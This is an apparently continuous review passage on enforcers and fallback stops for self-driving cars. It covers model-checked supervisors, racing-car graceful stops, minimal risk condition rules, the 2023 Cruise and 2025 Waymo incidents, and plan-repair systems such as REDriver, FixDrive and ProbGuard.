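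Three of the seven requirements are liveness properties, which no halting monitor can enforce on the road. A model checker can still prove them in advance for a model of the system. The team used SPIN, a program that searches through everything a model can do and either confirms a requirement or returns a run that breaks it. SPIN proved all seven requirements in a total of 247 seconds. The first took the longest, with 127 million transitions explored in 136 seconds. The team also checked that the car could reach its goal by giving SPIN the claim that it never does. SPIN found a counterexample in 0.6 seconds. Without that check, a supervisor that always parked the car at the first opportunity might have passed.

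The proof establishes less than the table suggests. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a car that took an hour to stop after a GPS failure would satisfy the last requirement. The formula for that requirement also mentions only sensor failures, although the sentence it translates covers every error. Under the usual order of operations, the printed formulas for *safeStop* and *unsafeStop* apply the condition on the safe-stop routine only to the last of the possible errors. After a GPS failure, they would accept either kind of stop, whatever the routine had done. The paper may just be missing a pair of brackets, but the model checker can't catch such a mistake because it checks only the formula it is given.

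The team also translated the supervisor into SPIN's language by hand. They assumed that the other components behave as described, including that the emergency brake can always stop the car. They left for future work how to decide when conditions are dangerous enough to call for a stop.

They then tried the supervisor on KTH's Research Concept Vehicle, an electric test car with cameras, lidar and GPS. They simulated a GPS failure during a drive, and the car stopped beside the road, as it had in simulation. The test shows that the software works as a whole, but it covered only one scenario and one kind of failure, so it doesn't show how often the routine would find a roadside stop in busy traffic.

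A driving policy could use such a supervisor directly. The red-light automaton now commands full braking, but a policy with more time to stop the car could request a safe stop and let the supervisor choose the place.

### Stopping a race car

In Krook and colleagues' design, the hardest braking is the last resort because of where the car would stop. At racing speed, braking that hard may also leave the car no longer facing forwards.

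*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes the safety software of a driverless car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a university racing competition in which cars reach 175 mph (about 280 km/h). An emergency stop locks the brakes and shuts off the engine. At high speed, locked wheels can lose grip and the car can spin. The preferred response is a "graceful stop", in which a program sets the desired speed to zero and the ordinary speed controller slows the car.

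A graceful stop depends on software that may itself have failed. Each important program therefore sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a health monitor. When a heartbeat goes missing, the monitor uses whatever still works:

| What has failed | How the car stops |
|---|---|
| The steering program | The graceful-stop program requests zero speed |
| The graceful-stop program | The health monitor requests zero speed itself |
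| The speed controller | The health monitor sends a moderate brake command |
| The link to brakes, throttle and steering | Somebody shuts off the engine by radio |

The graceful-stop program watches the health monitor's own heartbeat in return.

HALO also waits for different lengths of time before it stops the car, depending on which signal is lost. It allows 25 seconds without a signal from race control because parts of the track have poor radio coverage. A car at 40 m/s covers a kilometre in that time. The limit is 10 seconds for the link to the team's pit and half a second for satellite positioning. At 40 m/s, the car travels 20 metres in half a second, which is the longest distance that Harder and colleagues were willing to let it drive on estimates alone.

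Sometimes the car can keep driving after a program fails. In one recorded run, the program that selects the best position data crashed. The health monitor waited half a second, then passed on satellite positions instead, and the car continued. The monitor requested a graceful stop only when the program supplying the satellite positions crashed too.

The recordings come from real laps at Indianapolis and Las Vegas, but they include only one example of each type of fault. Harder and colleagues had little track time, and give no count of stops or comparison with emergency braking. They concede that the car will sometimes stop when it could safely have kept going. On a closed track, an unnecessary stop loses little except driving time, because there is usually no one behind the car.

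### The minimal risk condition

Driving on public roads requires an agreed definition of a good enough stop. The usual term is the minimal risk condition, which comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE's classification of driving automation into levels 0 to 5. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an ISO standard for these stops, adopts a definition of it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 3 car may rely on a person to take over, but a level 4 car must be able to reach the condition without one.

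*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) notes that J3016 sets no criteria for whether a stop is acceptable in a given situation. A car stopped on the hard shoulder meets J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition, and a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway arguably does too.

ISO calls the process of bringing the car to a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre. The simplest types are a straight stop and an in-lane stop, and ISO also provides for stopping on the shoulder. The aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, so sudden hard braking can't be the normal method. The car may break traffic rules while stopping, for instance by stopping in its lane. ISO doesn't specify when a car should begin the manoeuvre, because the industry doesn't agree on how to classify the causes.

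The early red-light enforcer makes a temporary stop, and the driving software resumes when the light turns green. By this standard, that isn't a minimal risk manoeuvre, because ISO reserves the manoeuvre for a system that can no longer continue driving, and the system can't return to normal operation automatically once the manoeuvre has begun.

*UN Regulation No. 157* turned the idea into law for automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself along a lane while a human driver remains available. According to the United Nations, it has been in force since 22 January 2021. The original rules covered speeds up to 60 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down within its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and switch on its hazard lights. Once stopped, it may not move again without manual input.

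GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records later amendments, effective January 2023, that raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. Stopping in the lane is more serious at the higher speed. Braking at 4 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, a car needs 40 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 174 metres from 130 km/h, and it then stands in the path of vehicles travelling at motorway speed.

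A broader regulation, for cars that drive themselves without a human driver as backup, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved it and that it was expected to take effect in about a month. The official notice gives a longer timetable. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation No. 185 to the countries party to the underlying agreement. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be adopted and enter into force after six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

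The accompanying guidance uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of a proposed text, the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition but not how or where. Under the guidance, the car should be standing still with its parking brake on. Possible outcomes include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

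This freedom is sensible because the options depend so much on the failure. But it also lets a stop satisfy the requirement and still be dangerous. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the April draft, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, a term the draft didn't define.

### San Francisco, October 2023

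Two events in San Francisco show the harm a stop can cause. Both involved the companies' own fallback systems. Neither tested a driving policy written as an automaton, so they provide no evidence about how well such a policy would work.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software had registered a collision from the side, and the car began to pull over to clear the lane. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 6 metres before it stopped again, and she was seriously injured.

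In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars. According to the recall notice, the collision software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

A good fallback system is supposed to pull over after a minor crash, and Krook and colleagues' design also ranks pulling over above stopping in the lane. In this case, stopping in the lane was much safer. The car's software misidentified the collision and selected a manoeuvre that would have suited the type it had identified.

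A check for obstacles along the new path wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the person was under the car, not in front of it. The software needed a rule based on past events, one that kept the car from moving after contact with a person until somebody had looked. An automaton can encode this rule with one extra state, which it enters when the predicate "contact with a person" is true. If the predicate is false because the sensors reported a side collision with something else, the automaton also lets the car pull over.

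### San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), some of Waymo's driverless taxis put on their hazard lights and stopped short of the intersections, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening (Fortune, 2025).

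Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The three-state red-light automaton would let a car drive through. Waymo's cars could also request confirmation of their choice from a remote employee, a precaution from the early days of the service. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The delays added to the congestion.

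Waymo gave no figures for the requests or the waiting times, but an example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose cars send 30 requests a minute and the staff can answer 20. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes. If the same cars sent 10 requests a minute, as on an ordinary day, the same staff would answer almost at once.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, noticed in the pictures that some stuck robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He suspects that some companies manage their queues badly, which would make the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. He calls this speculation, and Waymo later confirmed the backlog but not its cause.

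Any stop rule that runs in a whole fleet can stop many cars at once. Engineers usually test a stop by asking what happens to one car and the traffic around it, but a power cut makes the same predicate true in hundreds of cars within minutes. Together they close the road, even though each may be making a reasonable choice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of this happening during an earthquake, a flood or a fire.

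A car waiting for an answer may not have reached a minimal risk condition. Its software may treat the stop as only a pause, in which case nothing requires the car to look for a safer place. Smith has argued for four years that J3016 needs a minimum standard for these stops. He thinks a system that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4.

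Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they stop less and cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks the company had thought worthwhile. Waymo has also said it will revise its emergency plans.

### Leaving the stopped state

An absorbing state works well as a record of a violation, but it is a poor way to control the brakes because every stopped car has to move eventually. A practical design needs to separate the record of the violation from the command that holds the car, and to specify what may end that command.

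The simplest rule lets the car go once the reason for stopping has gone. The *Held* state in the red-light automaton works this way, releasing the car at green. This rule suits causes that the car can observe directly and that end clearly. If a sensor is faulty, the signal may come and go, and the car would start and stop with it.

HALO adds a timer for this reason. The speed controller keeps the desired speed at zero until it has received no stop request for five seconds. But a graceful-stop program that has crashed also sends no requests, and the speed controller can't distinguish a crash from the stop no longer being needed. HALO's health monitor handles this case by detecting the missing heartbeat and taking over. An enforcer that used the timer without the monitor would let the car move again after its own safety program had failed.

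A timer with no condition attached is hard to justify, because the woman under the Cruise car would have been in the same danger after five seconds or five minutes.

The other possibility is to require a person. Regulation 157 does this through the driver in the car. Krook and colleagues' supervisor requires a repair and a restart, which is reasonable for a research vehicle with its engineers nearby but much less reasonable for a taxi in a traffic lane. With driverless cars, the person is normally remote, like the technical supervisor in German law. Remote staff can recognise things that the software has missed, but they are limited in number and depend on the car's sensors and a working connection. The December power cut affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios. Smith adds that a remote assistant may propose a manoeuvre that the car's own software rejects as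 unsafe, so the car stays where it is.

With only a few more states, the automaton can record why the car stopped and apply a different condition for leaving to each cause. A car held at a red light can leave at green. A car that lost its GPS signal could leave after the signal has been steady for a while, perhaps with a remote employee's agreement, and a car that has touched a person should wait for somebody at the scene.

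A timer may be more useful for moving a stopped car to a better place than for letting it resume driving. If a car has stood in a live lane for a minute without an answer from its operator, it could move to the roadside and wait there. This would have kept some lanes open at dark traffic lights. Moving after a collision would repeat Cruise's mistake, so the automaton would first have to rule out contact with a person.

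## Repairing the planned path instead of stopping, 2024 onward

An enforcer could avoid many stops by correcting the plan, for example by slowing the car earlier or steering it back towards the middle of its lane. REDriver, which Sun and colleagues presented in 2024, corrects plans in this way. They called the enforcement in earlier work "blunt" and gave emergency braking as an example. That earlier work includes the automaton of Shankar and colleagues, which stops the car whenever the car breaks a rule.

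Some rules also require the car to move. Under the green-light part of the formal Chinese traffic-light rule, as written in *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), the car must exceed 0.5 m/s at some point in the next ten seconds if the light ahead is green and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. The red-light part, described earlier, sets a similar requirement for a car turning right. A car that an enforcer has stopped permanently at a junction therefore breaks the formal rule as soon as one of these deadlines passes.

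### Scoring a plan against a rule

REDriver's rules are formulas in signal temporal logic. This logic has operators for "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), like linear temporal logic, but its basic statements compare measured quantities, and its operators can have time limits. For example, F[0,3](speed < 0.5) means the speed is below 0.5 m/s at some point in the next three seconds.

An automaton reports only whether a plan breaks a rule. Signal temporal logic also gives each plan a robustness degree, a number for how far the plan is from breaking the rule. Zero or less counts as a violation. The number is built up from the parts of the formula:

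| Formula | Robustness degree |
|---|---|
| speed < 90 | 90 minus the speed |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over the period |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the period |

If the highest speed in a plan is 85 km/h, "always below 90" has a robustness of 5.

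Sun and colleagues apply this to the plan described earlier, in which the car crosses the stop line on red. The stop line is 44 metres ahead. A plan can comply with the red-light rule in several ways, such as staying more than 2 metres from the line or slowing below 0.5 m/s in time. The "or" in the formula takes the largest of their margins. For most of this plan, that is the distance margin, so the robustness is the distance to the line minus 2 metres.

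| Time | Planned position | Distance to the line | Light | Robustness up to this time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 44 m | green | 42 |
| 2 s | 13.34 m | 30.66 m | yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 24.83 m | 19.17 m | yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 35.85 m | 8.15 m | yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 44.75 m | 0.75 m past | red | 0 |

The last value is 0, however far the car has gone past the line, because "colour = red" contributes 0 when it is true. Here the robustness degree gives a useful warning as the car approaches the line, but it doesn't measure how serious the violation is.

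### Moving a waypoint

For each new plan, REDriver takes four steps:

1. It combines the plan with the predicted traffic and lights to work out the value of every variable in the rule at each time step.
2. It finds the first time step at which the robustness falls below a chosen threshold.
3. It calculates how strongly each variable at that step affects the robustness.
4. It changes the most influential variable that the car can control, such as its speed, lane or position.

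The threshold in the example is 10, so REDriver picks the waypoint at six seconds, where the robustness is 6.15. The light is still yellow then, and the car hasn't broken the rule.

The third step uses gradients. A variable's gradient is the change in robustness for each unit of change in the variable. "Smallest" and "largest" are awkward for this, because they can switch abruptly from one value to another. REDriver replaces "largest" with a smooth approximation,

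(1/a) · ln(e^(a·x₁) + … + e^(a·xₘ)), with a = 10,

and treats "smallest" in the same way. Almost all the influence then goes to the value that decides the result, and equal values share it. In the example, the stop line and the junction are both 8.15 metres away, so each distance has a gradient of 0.5. The gradient of the speed is less than one ten-millionth.

REDriver therefore changes the distance. To raise the robustness from 6.15 to 10 with a gradient of 0.5, it calculates a change of (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres, so it moves the six-second waypoint back from 35.85 to 28.15 metres, 15.85 metres before the line.

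The robustness at that step becomes 13.85, well above the target of 10, because the calculation treats the two distances as separate variables that each have half the influence, but moving the car changes both at once. Overshooting does no harm here, but in other cases a large change can make things worse. For example, if the speed must stay between 10 and 100, raising it from 8 to 103 lowers the robustness from −2 to −3. When this happens, REDriver halves the change until the robustness improves.

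The repair leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. To follow the repaired plan, the car would have to average 1.7 m/s for the two seconds before the moved waypoint and 8.3 m/s for the two seconds after it, and it would still cross the line on red. But Apollo keeps replacing its plan and REDriver checks each new one, so a series of repairs can hold the car back as it approaches the line.

A second module checks the commands that don't appear in the planned path. In fog, for example, it switches on the fog lights and hazard lights.

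### Results at three junctions

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver with Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL, a driving simulator. They chose three junctions where Apollo often broke the traffic-light law, and ran each one 100 times without REDriver and 100 times at each of 13 thresholds from 0 to 1.2. The numbers below are counts of runs in which the car obeyed the law.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Best threshold | Threshold 1.0 |
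|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 (at 0.7 and 0.9) | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 (at 0.9) | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 (at 0.6) | 43 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo failed because of the needless stops mentioned earlier, and REDriver made it drive on. At the double-lined junction, the average journey time fell from 71 seconds to 45. So the largest gains in the experiment came from making the car move, which an enforcer that can only brake could not do.

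The T-junction had heavy traffic, and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command there. This command overrides the planned path, so REDriver's repairs had no effect at those moments. At its best threshold, REDriver passed 55 of 100 runs, compared with 45 for Apollo alone, but the gap may be due to chance. It isn't statistically clear, 55 is the best of 13 results, and five of the 13 thresholds did worse than Apollo alone.

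At a threshold of 0, REDriver reacts only when the plan already breaks the rule, which can be too late. At 1.0 and above, it also changes many lawful plans, because their robustness is often exactly 1. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans REDriver changed from 3.6% to 42.6% at the single-direction junction and from 7.8% to 52.1% at the T-junction. The best threshold for the single-direction junction is therefore right next to one that loses most of the benefit. Sun and colleagues found the workable range by running the same scenarios in advance, but a car on an unfamiliar road wouldn't have those results.

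Checking a plan was fast enough, taking less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3 centimetres in 2.5 milliseconds. The repairs were small, moving the planned position by less than a metre on average.

### What REDriver leaves open

Sun and colleagues also tried REDriver on other Chinese traffic laws. It enforced all seven rules that the LGSVL simulator could test, though they counted a rule as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half of the runs. The simulator could not test seven others, mostly about lights and signals. For instance, its car has no working fog lights, so the command to switch them on had no effect.

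REDriver assumes that perception is accurate. Because it can make the car move, a perception error is more dangerous than it would be with an enforcer that only brakes. If a red light is misread as green, REDriver may push the car into the junction, whereas the braking enforcer would only fail to act.

It also ignores the links between variables, so it moves a waypoint without checking whether the car can brake or accelerate hard enough to reach it. Sun and colleagues explain that this check would take a full physical model of the car, which they consider almost the same as rebuilding the planner.

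A repair can also fail. Sun and colleagues prove that each change raises the smoothed robustness, but a plan can improve and still break the rule. The published algorithm passes the repaired plan on without a final check and has no fallback if the plan is still unlawful. The early red-light enforcer described above could serve as a fallback, braking only if the repairs had failed to slow the car by the time it reached its stopping distance.

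Lin, Xing and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich use a model of the car's motion in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024). They calculate two times for a faulty plan. The "time-to-violation" is when the plan breaks the rule, and the "time-to-comply" is the last moment at which the car can still switch to a lawful path. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 40 metres from a red light and its plan doesn't include a stop. It will cross the line after 2.9 seconds, which is the time-to-violation. Its stopping distance is 20.2 metres, so it has to begin its stop within 1.4 seconds, which is the time-to-comply.

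The car follows the original plan until the time-to-comply, and the repair replaces only the rest. A logic solver works out which parts of the rule the new path should satisfy. Reachability analysis then computes all the positions and speeds the car can reach while obeying the rule, and an optimizer looks for a path among them. If no lawful path exists, the calculation shows this in advance, and the car could brake in the remaining time.

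Lin and colleagues prefer repair to planning again from scratch because it takes less computing time and because frequent replanning can confuse other road users. Their method intervenes as late as possible, which gives the planner the most freedom but leaves no margin for error. If the road is wetter than the model assumes, it is already too late to comply. They tested the method in simulators and on a real vehicle. A repair can itself be a temporary stop. In one of the real drives, the repaired plan made the car halt before a stop line for the required time.

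### Changing the planner's settings

REDriver corrects each plan after the planner produces it. Three later systems from the same research group instead change the planner's settings, such as top speed or following distance, so that it produces better plans. The group tested all three mainly in scenarios where Apollo tended to fail, so the pass rates don't measure how much the systems would help in ordinary traffic.

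*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language for such settings, designed for passengers' preferences but also used to enforce traffic laws. Each rule has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional event that ends it. One rule limits Apollo to 15 km/h from 100 metres before a junction until it enters. Such a rule works like an automaton with two states, "on" and "off", neither absorbing. The actions include stopping, pulling over and "launch", which sets a stopped car moving again.

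Apollo passed at most 40% of its runs in ten scenarios without μDrive, and all of them with it. But people who knew the scenarios wrote the rules, and they also gave commands during the drive when Apollo couldn't recognise a situation, such as a congested junction. The result shows that changing the settings can prevent these violations if somebody knows which ones to change.

Most commands took effect in about 0.1 seconds, when Apollo made its next plan. A lane change took about one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Conflicts between rules are a greater concern. Under the language's formal definition, a new rule doesn't take effect if it sets the same variable as an active rule to a different value. For example, if an active rule sets the maximum speed to 40 km/h, a later fog rule that sets it to 30 has no effect. For a safety rule, the stricter value should apply.

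*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) looks for the right settings automatically, starting from the recording of a drive in which the car broke a rule. It uses the robustness degree to find two moments, the violation and the near miss before it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that can read images, receives a picture of each moment and the text of the broken rule, then writes a μDrive rule to prevent a repeat. This happens after the drive, so the model's slowness doesn't matter, and engineers can read the new rule and test it in a simulator before any car uses it.

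They compared the result with REDriver in eight scenarios. The last column gives the share of the model's suggestions that worked.

| What Apollo did wrong | Apollo passes | REDriver passes | Suggestions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to yield at a green light | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Failed to yield at a stop sign | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entered a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
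| Got stuck behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Drove too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Drove up to a jammed junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The car passed every run in all eight scenarios when it used a suggestion that worked. The score is perfect partly because Sun and colleagues kept only the suggestions that passed in the same scenario.

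REDriver found little to repair when Apollo failed to yield, because it uses Apollo's predictions and Apollo had wrongly predicted that the other car wouldn't be in its way. FixDrive's rule keeps larger distances whenever a vehicle is within 10 metres, whatever Apollo predicts.

Each suggestion cost less than $0.08 and took less than 15 minutes to produce. In the hardest scenario, 15% of the suggestions worked, so an engineer would need about seven attempts on average. Those would cost roughly 50 cents in total, and the engineer would have to test each one.

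Sun and colleagues also checked for side effects by applying all 22 repair programs in 269 of Apollo's standard scenarios. The car finished 253 of them, compared with 244 without the programs, and accidents fell from nine to eight. The car also spent less time standing still. On one of the three maps, the average stop time fell from 14 seconds to 6. In the remaining accidents, other road users hit the car, typically from behind after it had stopped at its destination.

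In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) describe a more general rule language, meant mainly for software agents built on language models. For driving, they reused the FixDrive rules and again reported 100% compliance in the eight scenarios, which shows that the new language can express the old rules. They then asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules from the laws, without examples. Its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. The rules failed at both traffic lights, and the speed rule for bad weather covered only the fast lane.

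One of the rules that worked went back to simply stopping the car, which it does suddenly whenever an obstacle is within 5 metres. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car can stop in 5 metres only from about 22 km/h or less. At higher speeds the rule acts too late, and in a narrow street it could stop the car beside every parked vehicle. Newer models would probably write better rules than o1 did, but the example shows that passing a scenario isn't enough, because a rule can prevent the recorded violation by stopping the car far too often.

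### Estimating the chance of a violation

ProbGuard uses a probability instead of the robustness degree that REDriver compares with a threshold. Wang and Wei point out that the robustness degree has different units in different rules. A value of 0.4 may mean 0.4 metres in one rule and 0.4 m/s in another, so a single threshold can't suit every rule.

ProbGuard starts with a finite automaton that counts down to a deadline. For the green-light rule, the automaton counts down 100 steps of 0.1 seconds and, if the car hasn't moved by then, enters a violation state it can't leave. ProbGuard combines this automaton with a Markov chain, a table of how likely the car is to go from one situation to another, which it learns from 30 recorded runs of the scenario. It uses the two to calculate the probability that the car will never reach the violation state, and raises an alarm if this probability falls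 below a threshold.

Wang and Wei measured the length of the warning in seven scenarios that ended in a violation, and false alarms in runs without one.

| Alarm if the probability of staying safe is below | Average warning, shortest to longest scenario | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

Only the first setting is usable, because the last one raises an alarm on every safe run. At the first setting, four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead. The other three came less than one second ahead, but a car at 50 km/h needs 2.6 seconds to stop. REDriver, at a threshold of 0.8, gave no warning in three of the seven scenarios, and only one of its other warnings came more than 1.2 seconds ahead.

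The comparison favours ProbGuard in one respect, because it had already learned from runs of each scenario. Wang and Wei had chosen most of the scenarios because they lead to violations, so ProbGuard's probabilities describe those scenarios and not streets in general. Their analysis found that a formal guarantee of accuracy would take between 185 and 1,016 runs instead of 30. Each ProbGuard check took about 100 milliseconds, many times longer than a REDriver check.

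In the driving tests, Wang and Wei measured only the warnings, not whether a car that acted on them would have avoided the violations. Engineers using ProbGuard choose how the car responds to an alarm, which could be to repair the plan, slow down or stop. False alarms were frequent at the stricter settings, so a car that came to a full stop at every alarm would often stop needlessly.

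## Enforcers that slow down or yield before they stop, 2025 to 2026

A false alarm does less harm if the car eases off the accelerator than if it stops. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups kept the automaton but replaced the stop with milder responses. Saumya Shankar, Srinivas Pinisetty and Partha Roop, three of the four people who proposed the stopping enforcer in 2020, belong to one of these groups. In *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic*, Su, Shankar and colleagues (2025) warn that delaying or terminating a system that controls a physical machine may be impractical. Their enforcer has to correct each error at once and keep the system running.

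### Correcting the speed

Su and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, as REDriver's designers did. One example covers a car approaching a red light:

(speed ≤ 30) U[5,10] (speed = 0).

U means "until". The speed must stay at or below 30 until it reaches 0, which must happen between 5 and 10 seconds after the start.

The method turns this formula into a timed transducer, an automaton with clocks that also produces an output at each transition. The output either leaves the signal unchanged or identifies the condition that the enforcer must restore. If the speed jumps to 34 after three seconds, the output identifies the first condition, and the enforcer replaces 34 with the nearest permitted value, 30. If the speed is still above 0 at ten seconds, the enforcer replaces it with 0. The automaton doesn't need an absorbing violation state, because the enforcer corrects each violation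 and continues running.

This makes sense for a speed that the software requests, but a real car can't drop from 30 km/h to 0 instantly. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, so an enforcer that first requested zero at the deadline would stop the car too late. Su and colleagues suggest checking the conditions slightly early, but their method for finding the smallest correction doesn't account for how quickly a car can slow down.

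In one test, the enforcer cut four speed spikes back to 30 and left the rest of the signal unchanged. The prototype took less than 0.2 milliseconds to correct signals with up to 20 violations of this rule. These tests checked the edited signals, not the movement of a car. The method also can't handle formulas that put one temporal operator inside another, such as the Chinese green-light rule described earlier, which puts "eventually within ten seconds" inside "always".

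### Fewer options as the gap closes

Pinisetty also worked on *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, which does model the car's motion. Its enforcer supervises a possibly faulty adaptive cruise control system and keeps the car more than 10 metres behind the one ahead. The cruise control can command the car to accelerate, cruise, decelerate, brake or stop, and the enforcer permits fewer of these actions as the gap closes.

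The highest safe speed at a gap of d metres is

v = √(v_f² + 2b(d − 10)),

where v_f is the speed of the car ahead and b is the braking rate. In the worked example, the car has a top speed of 120 km/h and starts 200 metres behind a car travelling at a constant 50 km/h. It can brake at 6 m/s². The formula then gives these limits:

| Gap | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 87 m or more | 120 km/h (the car's top speed) |
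| 70 m | 109 km/h |
| 50 m | 93 km/h |
| 30 m | 75 km/h |
| 20 m | 64 km/h |
| 10 m | 50 km/h |

The limit matches the braking distances calculated earlier. To stop from 120 km/h, the rear car would need 76.5 metres more than the front car would from 50 km/h, plus the 10-metre gap. The formula therefore allows for an emergency stop by the car ahead, but not for the delay before the brakes respond. At 120 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds uses up the whole 10-metre gap.

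A finite automaton receives the gap only as a symbol at each tick, such as "below 70 metres". A hybrid automaton also contains equations for what happens between ticks. In this one, the gap changes at a rate equal to the front car's speed minus the car's own speed, and the car's speed changes at the current acceleration. Each mode has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton is in that mode. By solving the equations, the enforcer can find when an invariant will fail and change mode at that moment.

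In the published example run, the controller can issue one command a second. The car starts 95 metres behind the car ahead, at 36 km/h. It may accelerate only when the gap is above 100 metres and must decelerate once the gap falls below 70.

| Time | Gap | Controller's command | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | Accelerate | Delays the command until 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
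| 5.22 s | 100.0 m | None | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | Accelerate | Suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 70.0 m | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

The last row depends on the equations. At nine seconds the gap is 79.2 metres and shrinking by 5.5 metres a second, so it will reach 70 metres 1.67 seconds later, at 10.67 seconds. An enforcer that checked the gap only once a second would not have reacted until 11 seconds.

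After 15 seconds the self-driving car is 56 metres behind the car ahead and travelling at 54 km/h, having slowed at just 1 m/s². Without the enforcer, the same commands would have brought it within 10 metres of the car ahead. An enforcer that could only stop the car would also have kept it from getting that close, but would have left it stationary on a fast road.

Acting between ticks matters less when the ticks are short. When a car at 120 km/h follows one at 50 km/h, the gap closes by 19 metres in a second but only 0.6 metres in one of Autoware's control steps. A finite automaton running at that rate could use the same thresholds almost as well. The predictions also assume that the car ahead keeps its speed. If it brakes at 6 m/s² just after a tick, the gap one second later is 3 metres smaller than predicted.

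The thresholds can also cause needless interventions. The enforcer delayed the first command to accelerate even though the car was slower than the one ahead and the gap was growing. It did so because the threshold it applied depends only on the size of the gap.

The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event on a laptop, which is fast enough for one-second ticks. However, the evidence comes from a single simulated run, and nobody has yet tried the enforcer on a vehicle.

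### Enforcers that can make the car move

*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, describes an enforcer that supervises a neural network driving a car on a simulated motorway. The enforcer is an abstract state machine, which resembles a finite automaton except that its states can hold numbers and other data. It compares the gap to the car ahead with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance described earlier. It can make the car go faster, go slower or change lane, but it has no emergency stop.

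The tests used two kinds of network, one trained to drive fast without crashing and one trained to crash. Overall, the car crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the enforcer and in one of 800 with it. The network trained to crash caused 200 of the 210 crashes, so these totals are a poor guide to ordinary driving. The normal network crashed in 10 of 200 runs without the enforcer and in none of 400 with it.

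The one crash with the enforcer happened on a three-lane road when the system made one decision a second. It received data on only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and these didn't include the nearest car in its own lane until it was overtaking another vehicle. With two decisions a second, the crash didn't recur in 100 runs.

The table shows how much the choice of response affected the normal network's results on a single-lane road. Each row covers 50 runs of 100 simulated seconds, with one decision per second.

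| Enforcer's rules | Crashes | Average distance | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| Slow down within the worst-case distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Slow down within the current safe distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| The same, but also speed up when the gap is large | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |

The worst-case rule calculates the required distance as if the car were at top speed and the vehicle ahead were stationary. It slowed the car until the vehicle ahead was out of sensor range. The network, which drove badly on an empty road, then stopped the car. The car covered 80 metres in 100 seconds without crashing, but stopping on a motorway is unsafe.

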